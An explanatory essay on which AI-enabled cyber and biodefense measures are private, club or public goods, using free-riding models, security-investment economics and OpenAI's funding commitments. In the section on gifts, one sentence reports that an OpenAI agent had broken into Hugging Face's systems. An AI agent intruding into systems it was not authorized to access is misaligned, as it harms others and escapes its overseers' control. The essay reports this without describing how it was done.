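# Which AI-enabled defenses are private, club or public goods

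## What makes a defense a private, club, common-pool or public good?

Economists classify goods and services by who can use them and by how much one person's use leaves for others. This helps predict who will pay for them. A baker can charge for every loaf, but a person who pays for a street lamp lights the road for all the neighbors. Similarly, some defenses against computer attacks and disease protect only the organization that buys them, while others also protect people who didn't buy them.

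"AI-enabled defense" here means AI systems that find software flaws, write fixes for them, detect network intruders, check genetic sequencing data for signs of a dangerous pathogen, or help design drugs and vaccines. AI may make any of these jobs cheaper or faster, but that alone does not determine who benefits, so the classification starts from ordinary economics.

### Two tests, four kinds of good

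A good is rival if one person's use leaves less of it for others. It is excludable if the supplier can, at reasonable cost, keep people who do not pay from using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives a grain of rice as an example of a rival good, since only one person can eat it, and a Bruckner symphony as an example of a non-rival good, since one listener can enjoy it just as much when another is listening too. Street lighting is not excludable, but land is, because an owner can use fences and the law to keep people out.

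Woolley's *Why public goods are a pedagogical bad* expresses rivalry as a pair of cost functions. If two users consume amounts x and y of a rival good, the supplier has to produce x + y. If the good is fully non-rival, the supplier has to produce only the larger amount, max(x, y). For example, two firms that each want ten hours of a security analyst's time need twenty hours in total, but two firms that want to read the same ten warnings need only ten warnings. Woolley also explains why rivalry and excludability are separate tests. Non-excludability means that nobody can keep extra users out, while non-rivalry means that keeping them out is wasteful because serving them costs nothing.

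| | Rival | Not rival |
|---|---|---|
| Excludable | Private good. Everyday: a pair of shoes. Security: an analyst's working hour. | Club good. Everyday: a film in an uncrowded cinema. Security: a members-only alert feed. |
| Not excludable | Common-pool resource. Everyday: a fishing ground. Security: a volunteer maintainer's attention. | Public good. Everyday: street lighting. Security: a published software fix. |

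(A maintainer is a person who reviews and releases changes to an open-source project, that is, to software whose code anyone may read and copy.)

Economists took about twenty years to assemble the table. In 1954 Paul Samuelson described goods whose consumption by one person "leads to no subtractions from any other individual's consumption", which covers non-rivalry but not exclusion. In 1965 James Buchanan published a theory of clubs, arguing that hardly any good is as purely public as Samuelson's definition required. Desmarais-Tremblay, in *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, credits Richard Musgrave with adding exclusion to the definition and, in a 1973 textbook, with the first two-by-two table. Vincent and Elinor Ostrom added common-pool resources in 1977. *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* (2022) recounts that they also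 insisted that both properties are matters of degree.

Buchanan's standard illustration is a swimming pool, according to the Fraser Institute's *Clubs and Externalities* (2023). The members have to decide how big a pool to build and how many people to admit, and each decision depends on the other. For a pool of a given size, each new member lowers everyone's share of the bill but adds to the crowding, so the members do best to stop admitting people once the saving no longer makes up for the crowding. For a given membership, a bigger pool is worth building until the extra space no longer justifies the extra cost. Security services differ widely in how quickly they get crowded. A help desk that ten companies share gets crowded much as a pool does, while a written warning is hardly less useful to each company when more companies receive it.

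When suppliers cannot exclude anyone, people can free ride by using a good that only others pay for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a radio station that costs 150 and is worth 100 each to Bob and Sally. If they split the cost, each gains 25. If Bob pays alone, he loses 50 and Sally gains 100. If neither pays, both get nothing. Bob does better by not paying, whatever Sally does. If she pays, he gains 100 instead of 25, and if she doesn't, he gets nothing instead of losing 50. The same is true for Sally, so nobody builds the station, even though it is worth 200 in total and costs 150. The result depends on the numbers, since someone who valued the station at more than 150 would pay for it alone.

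### Exclusion is often a choice

Whether a good in the table is rival depends mostly on the good itself, but whether it is excludable depends much more on law, prices and technology. Anyone with a receiver could once listen to a radio broadcast, but digital technology now lets a station shut out people who have not subscribed. Cars are private goods partly because locks are cheap and partly because the state prosecutes thieves. Woolley observes that many people would have thought it infeasible to charge drivers for using a big city's streets until London did it.

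The same security information can be a club good or a public good, depending on how it is shared. Suppose a company writes a one-page alert about a new method of attack. It can sell the alert to subscribers under a contract that forbids them to forward it, circulate it within an industry group whose members agree to share what they learn, or post it on its website. The alert is non-rival in all three cases, because an additional reader takes nothing from the others. It is a club good when a contract or membership rule limits who can read it, and a public good when it is posted openly. A company can later publish an alert it used to sell, but it can hardly take back one it has published.

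Exclusion lets a supplier charge for a good, but it is inefficient when the good is non-rival. CORE Econ's *Market successes and failures* points out that a cinema with empty seats turns away people it could admit for nothing, and that private suppliers will not provide a non-rival good at the efficient level even when they can exclude. Econlib's *Public Goods* treats this as less of a problem, because a business that can exclude will try to serve as many paying customers as possible and will offer some of them lower prices to do it. In the case of the subscription alert, the fee pays for the analysts who write it, but it also leaves some companies unwarned that the seller could have warned at almost no cost.

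Governments, like sellers, can exclude others from using a good. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues discuss the hope that AI itself could be a global public good, which every country could use without leaving less for the rest. They contrast this hope with the Biden administration's moves in January 2025 to restrict transfers of AI technology abroad, which could divide the world into countries with the technology and countries without it.

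### Why a defense has to come apart first

*Polycentric Defense* (Coyne and Goodman, 2020) shows that whether missile defense is a public good depends heavily on the unit considered, such as a city or a country, one interceptor or a whole system. An interceptor that protects a city protects every house in it, and protecting one house leaves the neighbors no worse off. A nationwide system may be non-rival across the nation, but a single interceptor cannot guard New York and Los Angeles at once. Excluding people also gets easier at a larger scale. A system built around New York can easily leave out San Francisco, although it is hard to leave one house on a block unprotected. A bomb shelter serves the same purpose as missile defense, but it can be closed to everyone except members.

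Computer security can be divided in the same way. Rosenzweig, in *Cybersecurity and Public Goods*, calls it "a bundle of various goods" and classes firewalls and intrusion-detection systems as private goods, a secure network as a club good and threat information as a public good. The general approach is right, but classing security software as a private good is doubtful. Rosenzweig treats the software as rival because its use affects other people, but that is a side effect. A good is rival when one person's use leaves less for others, and one firm's copy of a detection program leaves just as many copies for everyone else. The program fits better among club goods, while the machine that runs it and the person who watches its alarms are private goods.

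The same exercise works for a single software flaw. Suppose an AI system searches an open-source library (a package of code that many other programs use) and finds a flaw that would let an outsider take control of any server running the library.

The computing power used for the search is a private good. An hour of processor time used on this library cannot also be used on another, and the company that rents out the processor can cut off a customer who does not pay.

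Knowledge of the flaw is non-rival among defenders, because copying a description of it takes no effort. During the embargo, when the people who know of the flaw keep it secret while they prepare a fix, the knowledge is also excludable, which makes it a club good. Publication makes it a public good, but an unusual one, because attackers can also read how to break in, which may leave the owner of an unfixed server worse off.

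The maintainer's time is a common-pool resource if the maintainer is a volunteer who accepts reports from anyone. An hour spent checking one report can't be spent on another, and the people who send reports don't have to pay for that time. If AI makes reports easier to produce, more people will draw on the same hours. If a company hires the maintainer, the hours it pays for become a private good.

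The published fix is about as close to a pure public good as security gets. The open-source license lets anyone take it, and a million downloads leave it intact. (Even so, a vendor that adapts the fix to an old version of the software, and gives the adapted version only to paying customers, is selling a club good.)

Installing the fix on a server is again a private good. It takes an administrator's time, and perhaps a restart during the working day, and it directly protects only that server. Somebody has to repeat the work for every other server.

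A single repair involves all four types of good, and funding one part of it does not fund the others. Donating computing time to a search for flaws produces more reports but gives the maintainer no more time to read them. Even a perfect fix protects only the users who have installed it.

### Public goods, externalities and government supply

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone who had no part in the decision. Factory smoke is the usual harmful example. For a beneficial one, Coyne and Goodman cite work by Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt on Lojack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets police track a stolen car. Thieves cannot tell which cars have one, so wider use deters theft in general and protects drivers who never bought one. Each transmitter is still a private good. It sits in one car, and its owner paid for it and had a reason to buy it even though strangers also benefit.

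One more unit of a public good costs c and is worth b₁ to the first person, b₂ to the second, and so on up to bₙ for the nth. Samuelson's condition for the right amount, in money terms, is b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ = c. Woolley splits the left side into b₁, which is the first person's private benefit, and the remaining terms, which are an externality for everyone else. A buyer who counts only b₁ will stop too early, and the good will be underprovided, meaning that supply is below the level at which the total benefit of one more unit equals its cost.

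Every public good creates externalities, but many things with externalities are not public goods. Installing a software patch is one example. A company that patches its server also closes a route by which attackers could reach its customers, but it has its own reason to patch even if the customers don't contribute. It may do so later than they would like. Private security can also harm other people, as when a visible lock sends a burglar next door. Kobayashi (2005), in *An Economic Analysis of the Private and Social Costs*, contrasts locks and safes, which are private goods, with security information, which has the features of a public good, and notes that uncoordinated spending on locks and safes can produce too much security.

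Whether a good is public does not depend on whether the government supplies it. A hospital can turn a patient away from heart surgery, and an hour in the operating theater serves one patient, so surgery is a private good even where the state pays for all of it. In Woolley's figures for 18 rich countries, health accounts for 7 to 19 percent of government spending and defense for 1 to 6 percent. Governments evidently buy a great deal for reasons other than the two tests, such as redistribution. A volunteer who publishes a software fix supplies a public good without government involvement. A state agency that pays an analyst to guard its own network is buying a private good.

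People most often confuse these ideas when discussing national defense. In *Economists Have No Defense*, Coyne and Lucas (2016) reviewed 50 textbooks from three common undergraduate economics courses and found that they overwhelmingly presented national defense as a public good and rarely mentioned that governments might supply it badly. A student could easily conclude that anything called "defense" is a public good and that the state must therefore provide it. Such a student would miss a distinction made in an Econlib essay on defense, that everyone may gain from defense without gaining from every expenditure that carries the label.

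The textbooks are partly right, though. Woolley, who is skeptical of the category, still counts pure deterrence as a public good, because an enemy who decides not to attack a country spares everyone in it. Coyne and Goodman's cases show only that interceptors, shelters and metal detectors are rival or excludable or both, and that many threats are local. They also argue that private and local groups can supply much more of defense than economists usually assume. That claim needs separate evidence, because a good can be local and still attract free riders. By their own account, a city's police force is such a good, because its benefits have the features of a public good inside the city but fade beyond it.

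## When does anyone pay for a good that all can use?

Samuelson's condition, that everyone's benefits from one more unit add up to its cost, also applies to ordinary goods. Buchanan's chapter *Pure and Impure Public Goods* shows that markets for ordinary goods meet it without anyone trying. Nobody else benefits when a person eats a loaf of bread, so that person's benefit is the whole sum. Someone who stops buying when another loaf is no longer worth its price has bought the right amount. People who buy a public good this way buy too little, because they don't count the benefit to others.

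### One large beneficiary

A software fix either exists or doesn't, so here the condition is that the total benefit exceeds the cost. Suppose a fix to a shared library costs $500,000 and 1,000 companies would each gain $2,000 from it, for a total benefit of $2 million. If every company paid $500, each would be $1,500 better off. But no company will spend $500,000 to gain $2,000, and none has a selfish reason to contribute even $500 unless its contribution decides whether the fix gets made.

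If a cloud company also runs the library on its own servers and would gain $600,000 from the fix, it pays the whole bill and comes out $100,000 ahead. The other 1,000 companies get their $2 million benefit without paying. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" if it has a member who gains enough to pay alone. The outcome depends on how concentrated the benefit is. If the extra $600,000 had been spread across 300 more small companies instead, still no company would pay for the fix.

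AI can make a group privileged by lowering the cost of the fix. If the cost fell to $1,500, any one of the small companies would gain by paying for it alone.

Even a large beneficiary may pay for too little defense, because it ignores what others gain. Suppose a further round of testing costs $50,000 and is worth $20,000 to the cloud company and $100 to each of the others. The total benefit is $120,000, but nobody orders the tests because no one would gain as much as they cost. If there were a second cloud company of the same size, each would gain $100,000 by paying and $600,000 if the other paid, so both may wait while the flaw stays open.

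The payer also decides what to buy, so the cloud company may fix only the library versions it runs. Blomquist and colleagues raise a similar concern that powerful states might contribute to AI safety by setting standards that mainly serve their own interests.

### Sum, weakest link and best shot

In the fix example, contributions add up. Hirshleifer pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) that they can also combine in other ways, and that free riding depends on how they combine. Varian applied the idea to computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) and illustrated it with the walls of a city. The city's safety may depend on the builders' total work on one wall (sum), the height of the wall's lowest point (weakest link) or, if there are several walls, the height of the highest one (best shot).

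In Varian's model, each party chooses an amount of effort x, which costs it c per unit, and receives a value v if the system works. The chance that the system works is P(F), where F is the combined effort, equal to x₁ + x₂ in the sum case, min(x₁, x₂) in the weakest-link case and max(x₁, x₂) in the best-shot case. P rises with F, but by less and less. Each party maximizes P(F)·v − c·x, so a party working alone would stop adding effort when v times the increase in P from one more unit equals c.

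An example shows how much the rule matters. It assumes that P = 1 − e^(−F), so each unit of combined effort removes about 63 percent of the remaining risk, and that a unit of effort costs $10,000. A working system is worth $200,000 to company A and $50,000 to company B. The last column instead has ten companies like A. Each cell gives the chance that the system holds if the companies choose separately, followed by the chance that would be best for the group.

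| How efforts combine | AI-enabled example | A and B | Ten companies like A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Donated computing time to search a library for flaws | 95%, best 96% | 95%, best 99.5% |
| Weakest link | AI checks at every clinic on a shared network | 80%, best 92% | 95%, best 95% |
| Best shot | AI design of a drug against a new virus | 95%, best 96% | 95%, best 99.5% |

Donated computing time adds up as long as the donors search different parts of the library. Company A donates three units and B donates none, because B would have stopped at 1.6 units and A has already supplied more than that. In general, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work. With ten equal companies, the total stays at three units even though ten times as much is at stake, so the shortfall grows with the size of the group.

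The party that does the work may not be the one that can do it most cheaply. A bank with a great deal to lose might search the library itself, even though a specialist with little at stake could do it for a quarter of the cost. In practice the bank can hire the specialist, so this waste is easier to fix than free riding.

Clinics that share a patient-records network are closer to the weakest link. If an intruder who gets into one clinic can reach all of them, extra effort at the most careful clinic achieves nothing. It also makes free riding pointless, since a clinic that cuts its own effort lowers its own protection. Ten equal clinics therefore choose the right level without any help, provided that each expects the others to do their part. (If each expects the others to do nothing, doing nothing is also an equilibrium.)

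Because B has less at stake than A, it stops at 1.6 units. A then stops there too, and the system holds only 80 percent of the time. Reaching the best level would be worth $24,000 to A but only $6,000 to B, and each would have to spend about $9,200 more. If A paid B $5,000 toward the extra work, both would gain. Larger groups are more likely to include a member with high costs, and Varian finds that weakest-link systems become less reliable as the group grows.

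In the search for a drug, only the best design counts. OpenAI announced in May 2026, in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, that it was expanding access to its GPT-Rosalind model for vetted biodefense developers. This access makes the search cheaper, but a laboratory that expects another to find a better drug still has little reason to start. Cheng (2005) showed in *Redundancy and Reliability* that adding backups can likewise make a system less reliable, because each person who could do a task relies on the others to do it.

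Hirshleifer found more underprovision in the best-shot case than in the sum case, while Varian found the same amount in both. They differ probably because each unit of effort in Varian's model costs a party the same however much it has already done, so one party does everything in both cases. If each further unit costs more, several parties will contribute to a sum, and their small contributions will help, whereas in a best shot they would be wasted. Hirshleifer's assumption of rising costs seems closer to real security teams, which have limited staff.

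Laboratory experiments support Hirshleifer's ranking, in which people free ride least under the weakest link and most under the best shot. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1987), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people contribute under all three rules. The results strongly confirmed the theory's predictions when participants moved in turn, but when they moved simultaneously, they got only part of the way to the theoretical ideal. Harrison and Hirshleifer also note that people free ride far less than traditional theory predicts, so the percentages in the table probably understate voluntary effort.

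When parties act in turn, a large beneficiary can also avoid paying by committing first. Suppose B's stake in the sum case is $60,000 instead of $50,000, and A can commit before B does. If A does all the work, it expects about $160,000 after costs. If A commits to doing nothing, B will do enough to bring the chance of success to 83 percent, and A expects about $167,000. A therefore holds back, and the system is less safe than if the two had chosen at the same time. This works only if B believes that A won't step in later.

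Courts can change these incentives by making a party pay for other people's losses. In the sum case, Varian shows that it is enough to fine the party with the lowest cost of effort, if the fine equals what the others lose when the system fails. The weakest-link case is harder because if A has to compensate B for every failure, B has no reason to make any effort, and the system is only as strong as B. Varian's solution is a negligence rule, under which a party owes nothing if it has met a standard of care.

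### Bundling, exclusion and pledges

Without a large beneficiary or a court, a supplier can still try to fund a public good privately, for example by bundling it with something people have to buy. OpenAI has published the design of its "Defense Factory", in which AI agents find flaws, confirm them and prepare tested fixes for review. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) invites other defenders to adapt the approach. The design is free to read, but anyone who follows it will need AI models, which OpenAI sells, including through more than 35 partner products and services.

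Bundling fails when a rival can sell the paid part without funding the free part. For example, a competing AI company can tell its own customers to follow OpenAI's design, and it has no design costs to recover. Bundling also favors public goods that help to sell something, so it will not produce a fix for an old library that no paying customer asks about.

If a seller can exclude non-payers, a company's rivals can't use the good without paying for it. Harold Demsetz argued in 1970 that competing private firms can produce a non-rival good efficiently if they can exclude non-payers and charge different customers different prices. To see why different prices matter, suppose 500 companies would gain $3,600 each from the $500,000 fix and another 500 would gain $400 each. At a price of $400 everyone buys, but the seller takes in only $400,000. Any single price high enough to cover the cost is more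 than the second group will pay. To serve everyone and still cover its cost, the seller must offer the second group a discount, which requires telling the two groups apart.

Excluding people who don't pay is even harder in security. A customer who has received the corrected code can pass it on, and attackers may reach a paying company through one that went without the fix. Exclusion works better when the service runs on the seller's own computers, as with members-only access to a strong AI model.

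A pledge drive can fund a good without excluding anyone from it. In its simplest form, each of the 1,000 companies promises $500, and nobody pays unless all of them sign. A company that signs can't lose money, but it may not bother if it expects the drive to fail. In 1998 Alexander Tabarrok proposed a remedy, the dominant assurance contract, in which the organizer pays a bonus to those who signed if the drive fails. Suppose the bonus is $50. A company that refuses to sign gains nothing, while one that signs gains $1,500 if all the others sign and $50 if any of them refuses. Each company therefore does better by signing whatever the others do, so in theory they all sign and the organizer never has to pay the bonus.

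The contract works only if every company values the fix at more than $500 and reads the offer. If one of them doesn't reply, the drive fails and the organizer owes the other 999 a total of $49,950. The organizer could ask for $1,000 from any 500 companies instead, but then a company that expects 500 others to sign will stay out and use the fix for free. If the flaw is secret, the organizer also can't describe it to 1,000 companies without risking a leak to attackers, and companies that don't know what they are buying can't judge what it is worth.

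### Gifts and the OpenAI Foundation

Donors can pay for public goods without recovering the cost from anyone. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is now among the wealthiest donors. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) put its stake in the company at roughly $130 billion. The Foundation has committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", its term for preparing society for the risks of AI. As of December 2025, it had not set a timetable for spending the money, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025).

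In early 2026, the Foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following twelve months in resilience, life sciences, jobs and community programs together. The resilience work would start with children, biosecurity and the safety of AI models. By about June, cybersecurity had been added. Wojciech Zaremba, who leads the program, wrote then in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the Foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in resilience grants and would announce them soon. That is about 0.1% of the value of the Foundation's stake in OpenAI, and it is shared among four areas, including cybersecurity.

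The $130 million figure seems to be the latest. On October 1 the OpenAI Foundation's home page still listed Zaremba's essay as its most recent news on resilience, and none of the ten headlines on its news list in early November announced the grants. The Foundation can publish such details quickly when it is ready. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) names 163 nonprofits that will share $50 million from a different fund. The Foundation may already have paid out some of the resilience money, but outsiders can't yet tell how much of it is for computer security or what it buys.

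Zaremba says the Foundation expects to concentrate its cyber money on important organizations with fewer resources, because they will find it harder to set up AI defenses in time, while large companies can spend heavily on their own systems. This argument is about poverty more than free riding. A small water utility may be unable to afford even protection that mainly benefits itself. Free riding can happen among organizations with plenty of money. For example, 1,000 rich banks may all decline to pay for a fix that they all use. Funding the utility would not pay for that fix, but it does make sense in a weakest-link system, where raising the poorest member's protection raises everyone's.

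In September 2026 OpenAI itself, as distinct from the Foundation, made a larger commitment of $1 billion in subsidized access to its Daybreak security models, along with training and technical support. Water and electricity utilities, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers have priority. Most of this is a gift in kind, so its dollar value depends on what OpenAI would otherwise charge.

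A gift displaces other money when someone else would have paid without it. If a foundation pays for the $500,000 fix when the cloud company was about to, the gift saves the company money and adds no security. If there is no cloud company, the gift adds the whole fix. The same displacement occurs in Varian's model when efforts add up, because each party reduces its own effort by the amount someone else supplies. In the weakest-link case, a gift can lead others to do more. If a donor pays for B to do 2.5 units instead of 1.6, A will raise its own effort to match.

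By this reasoning, the Foundation's focus on organizations that can't pay should keep displacement low. Some will remain, because a city that receives free security tools may cut the budget it had set aside for them. Nobody can measure this for the resilience grants until the recipients are known.

There is more reason to doubt that the gifts will last. OpenAI aims to have its $1 billion used within six months, by about March 2027. A water utility will still need protection after that, and may have to pay for it, find another donor or go without. A published fix or design stays useful after the money stops, so short-term gifts suit one-off public goods better than continuing services. A company's reasons for giving can also change. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that the pledge came after one of OpenAI's agents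 had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and while OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. The Foundation has a longer horizon, but its wealth rises and falls with the value of one company.

### Four questions to ask about a defense

The ways of paying for a defense described above depend on a few facts about it, which four questions bring out.

1. **Who gains?** If nearly all the benefit goes to the buyer, an ordinary market will do. If much of it goes to other people, the way their efforts combine affects how much they will free ride.
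2. **Can the supplier keep non-payers out?** If so, it can fund the defense from fees.
3. **Is one beneficiary large enough to pay alone?** That party may fund the defense for everyone, at the level and in the form that suit its own needs, unless it can leave the bill to someone else.
4. **Can the supplier sell the benefit before the threat arrives?** Companies buy network monitoring every month because attacks never stop. A vaccine against a virus that has not yet appeared has no patients, and by the time it does, it may be too late to build the factory.

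A favorable answer to the third question can make up for an unfavorable answer to the second, as it does for the $500,000 fix. An unfavorable answer to the fourth is harder to make up for, because even a good that is easy to withhold from non-payers earns nothing until somebody wants to buy it, and the supplier has to cover its costs until then.

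## Is a firm's hardening of its own network a private good?

When a firm hardens its own network, it gets most of the benefit. Hardening means making a system more difficult to break into, for example by installing patches, requiring a second proof of identity at login or limiting which files each account can open. A firm that does this avoids ransom demands, lost working days and lawsuits.

Hardening a whole network, like installing a single fix, takes staff time, which is a private good. Software is easy to copy, but somebody has to make it work on each network. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, point out that every company has its own technical environment, so each has to adapt new defenses to it at its own expense.

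A firm that hardens its own network also affects others. It is less likely to pass an infection on to its partners, but it may drive attackers toward other targets. Whether it spends too little or too much from society's point of view depends on which effect is larger. The natural starting point is what the firm would spend if it considered only its own interests.

### What a firm would spend for its own sake

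*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) models a firm that wants to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. An attack comes with probability t and succeeds with probability v, called the vulnerability. A successful attack costs the firm λ, so the expected loss without further spending is vL, where L = tλ. The firm chooses only z, the amount it spends on security, which lowers the chance that an attack succeeds from v to S(z, v). It picks the z that maximizes (v − S(z, v))·L − z, which means it keeps spending until one more dollar cuts the expected loss by only one dollar.

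Suppose a breach would cost a manufacturer $10 million and has a 40 percent chance of happening this year, so the expected loss is $4 million. Assume, as in the earlier examples, that each unit of effort removes about 63 percent of the remaining risk, and that a unit costs $1 million. After the firm spends z million dollars, the expected loss is 4e^(−z) million dollars. The firm keeps spending until another dollar would reduce the expected loss by only a dollar. This happens when 4e^(−z) = 1, so it spends ln 4 million dollars, or about $1.39 million, which is 35 percent of the original expected loss. The firm accepts the remaining 10 percent chance of a breach because reducing it further would cost more than it would save.

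On the same assumption, a firm with an expected loss of x million dollars spends ln(x) million, or ln(x)/x of that loss. This fraction peaks at 1/e, about 37 percent, when the expected loss is about $2.7 million, and falls to 23 percent at $10 million. A firm that expects to lose $1 million or less spends nothing, because even the first dollar saves no more than a dollar.

Gordon and Loeb found the same 37 percent ceiling for two broad classes of the function S, and note that the best amount to spend is usually well below it. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) describes an imaginary maker of household appliances with data worth $100 million and a 60 percent chance of a breach. The expected loss is $60 million, but the firm stops after spending $4 million because a fifth million would save less than it cost.

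A firm also shouldn't always spend the most where it is most vulnerable. Suppose an attack is certain and would cost $10 million if it succeeded, and that spending $1 million squares the chance of success, as one of Gordon and Loeb's functions allows. For a system with a 50 percent vulnerability, the chance falls to 25 percent, which cuts the expected loss by $2.5 million. At 99 percent, the chance falls only to about 98 percent, which saves $99,000. At 5 percent, the expected loss is only $500,000 to begin with, and the spending saves $475,000 of it. The firm should therefore spend the $1 million only on the system with the 50 percent vulnerability.

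These results depend on strong assumptions. The firm makes a single decision about a single threat, and it cares only about the average outcome. It can lower its vulnerability but not the chance of an attack. Each additional dollar reduces vulnerability by less than the one before, and no amount of spending makes the system perfectly safe. Gordon and Loeb exclude national and public assets, and any other case where the loss could be catastrophic.

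The ceiling also depends on the shape of S. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed functions that satisfy all the original assumptions and justify spending up to half the expected loss. Without one technical condition on smoothness, the figure can approach 100 percent. For example, a firm might have 39 obsolete machines that each account for an equal share of a $4 million expected loss. Replacing one costs $100,000 and saves about $103,000, so the firm should replace them all, at a total cost of $3.9 million. Mathematicians later proved the 37 percent rule for a large family of functions, but Willemson's objection that nobody had matched the functions to real systems applies to that proof as much as to his counterexamples. The 37 percent figure is more useful as a warning against spending nearly as much as the expected loss than as a budget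 target.

### When a partner's network is a way in

Gordon and Loeb model a firm in isolation, but most firms exchange data with suppliers and customers. Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, studied what happens when one party's neglect can harm another that has protected itself. In their main example, an airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but a bomb may arrive in a bag transferred from another airline. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 came from Malta and reached the plane in London by way of Frankfurt.

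The same model fits two firms with connected networks. In this version, adapted from an example by Kunreuther and Heal, a breach costs a firm L = 1,000. An unprotected firm has a 20 percent chance (p) of a direct breach, and an unprotected partner has a 20 percent chance (q) of infecting the other firm. Hardening costs c and stops all direct breaches but no infections from the partner. A second breach does no further damage. If c is 180, the firm's expected cost is as follows.

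| | Partner hardens | Partner does not harden |
|---|---|---|
| Firm hardens | 180 | 380 |
| Firm does not harden | 200 | 360 |

If the partner hardens, the firm's only remaining risk is a direct breach, with an expected loss of pL = 200. Hardening removes that risk for 180, so the firm hardens too. If the partner doesn't harden, a firm that also doesn't harden expects to lose 200 from direct breaches and 160 from infection, because infection adds a loss only in the 80 percent of cases in which the firm hasn't already been breached. Hardening would still leave an expected loss of 200 from infection, so it would save only pL(1 − q) = 160, which is less than it costs. At any cost between 160 and 200, it is therefore stable for both firms to harden and also stable for neither to, even though in this example each firm pays 180 if both harden and expects to lose 360 if neither does.

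Each firm is willing to pay for hardening if the other does, so the problem is a lack of assurance rather than free riding. A contract that requires both to harden would solve it. So would a fine of slightly more than 20 for failing to harden, and neither firm would ever have to pay it because both would harden. Free riding begins when the cost is above 200. At 250, for example, each firm would still prefer that both harden, because 250 is less than 360, but a firm whose partner has hardened does better to accept a loss of 200 than to spend 250. Hardening by both firms is worth its cost up to 360, but they may fail to harden when the cost is between 160 and 360.

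Neglect by others discourages a firm from hardening more in a larger network. Kunreuther and Heal assume that one infected computer can infect every other computer on the network. In a network of n firms, a firm will then pay at most pL(1 − q)^(n−1) to harden if none of the others do. With the numbers above, that is 160 for two firms, about 27 for ten and less than 3 for twenty. For ten airlines it would be about 163, because a bomb can explode on only one plane. Each firm's protection is a private good, but the harm from a virus is non-rival. A virus can damage one computer and remain just as dangerous to the next, which is why Kunreuther and Heal call it a public bad.

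The incentive reverses if hardening protects a firm from infection by any route, as Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar (2016) assume in *Network security and contagion*. In the two-firm example, hardening would then save 360 if the partner was unprotected and only 200 if the partner was protected, so a careless partner would give the firm more reason to harden. Both assumptions describe real defenses. A patched computer was immune to the WannaCry worm of 2017 whether the worm came from the internet or from another computer on the same network. But a login check does little against an intruder who has stolen a trusted supplier's credentials, so it is closer to the luggage case.

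Firms can also protect themselves against their partners' weak security. Kunreuther and Heal mention that El Al, unlike other airlines at the time, screened bags transferred from other carriers. A firm does the equivalent when it treats traffic from its partners as untrusted or limits a supplier's account to a few files. These measures cost extra, but they make part of the shared risk private again.

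### Losses that the firm doesn't count

A breach can also harm people with no network connection to the firm. In 2017 attackers took records on about 148 million Americans from the credit reporting agency Equifax. Murphy and Stone report that the company paid at least $380 million to compensate them, or about $2.57 a person.

*Investing in Cybersecurity* describes a 2015 extension of the Gordon-Loeb model that counts the loss to other organizations and individuals as well as the firm's own loss from a breach. The 37 percent ceiling then applies to the expected total. If the manufacturer's expected loss is $4 million and the expected loss to others is $6 million, the ceiling rises from about $1.5 million to about $3.7 million.

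Under the 63 percent assumption, the best amount for everyone together is ln 10, or $2.30 million. The firm spends $1.39 million, about $0.9 million too little. That shortfall is much smaller than the $2.2 million rise in the ceiling, because the ceiling doesn't estimate how much more the firm should spend. The extra $0.9 million would cut the chance of a breach from 10 percent to 4 percent.

The shortfall can also be large compared with the harm to others. In this example, a firm with an expected loss of $1 million spends nothing on security. If others stand to lose another $0.5 million, the best amount for the firm to spend, counting both losses, is about $0.41 million, or 81 percent of the loss to others. Using the extension to estimate an economy-wide shortfall would require measuring the losses to outsiders and how well security spending works.

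Acemoglu and colleagues add that the shortfall varies with a firm's position in the network. In their model, an attack hits one member at random and spreads through every connected member that isn't immune. When protection is so costly that every member buys only a little, they all buy less than would be best for the group. The largest increase should come from the members that infections have to pass through to reach others, which they call gatekeepers. An IT supplier that connects hundreds of clinics is a gatekeeper, but its incentive to buy protection depends on its own exposure, not on how many clinics it shields.

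### Pushing attackers elsewhere

The argument so far assumes that attackers choose their targets at random. If they can see which firms have good defenses, they may attack others instead. Acemoglu and colleagues show that firms may then spend more on defense than is best for the group.

In a simple case, an attacker has time to attack only one of two unconnected firms, and a successful attack costs the victim 1,000. Attacks succeed 40 percent of the time against an ordinary firm and 30 percent of the time against a hardened one. Hardening costs 120. If neither firm hardens, each is equally likely to be the target and has an expected loss of 200. If one firm hardens, the attacker turns to the other, so the first firm's cost falls to 120 and the second's rises to 400. The second firm then hardens as well. Each firm now has an expected loss of 150 and pays 120 for hardening, so both are worse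 off, at 270, than if neither had hardened.

Evidence of displacement among real firms is weak. Acemoglu and colleagues' result is theoretical, so it shows that displacement can outweigh contagion but not how often it does. Murphy and Stone offer indirect support. They argue that before AI, attackers had plenty of vulnerable companies to target but too few skilled people, and cite an estimate that turning a flaw into a working attack took about three weeks. An attacker with limited time and many easy targets would probably move on from a difficult one. To measure displacement, researchers would have to track which targets the same attackers chose before and after some firms hardened their networks.

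Hardening also doesn't always displace attacks onto other computers. WannaCry spread by itself to hundreds of thousands of computers, and a computer that resisted the worm sent no extra copies to the others.

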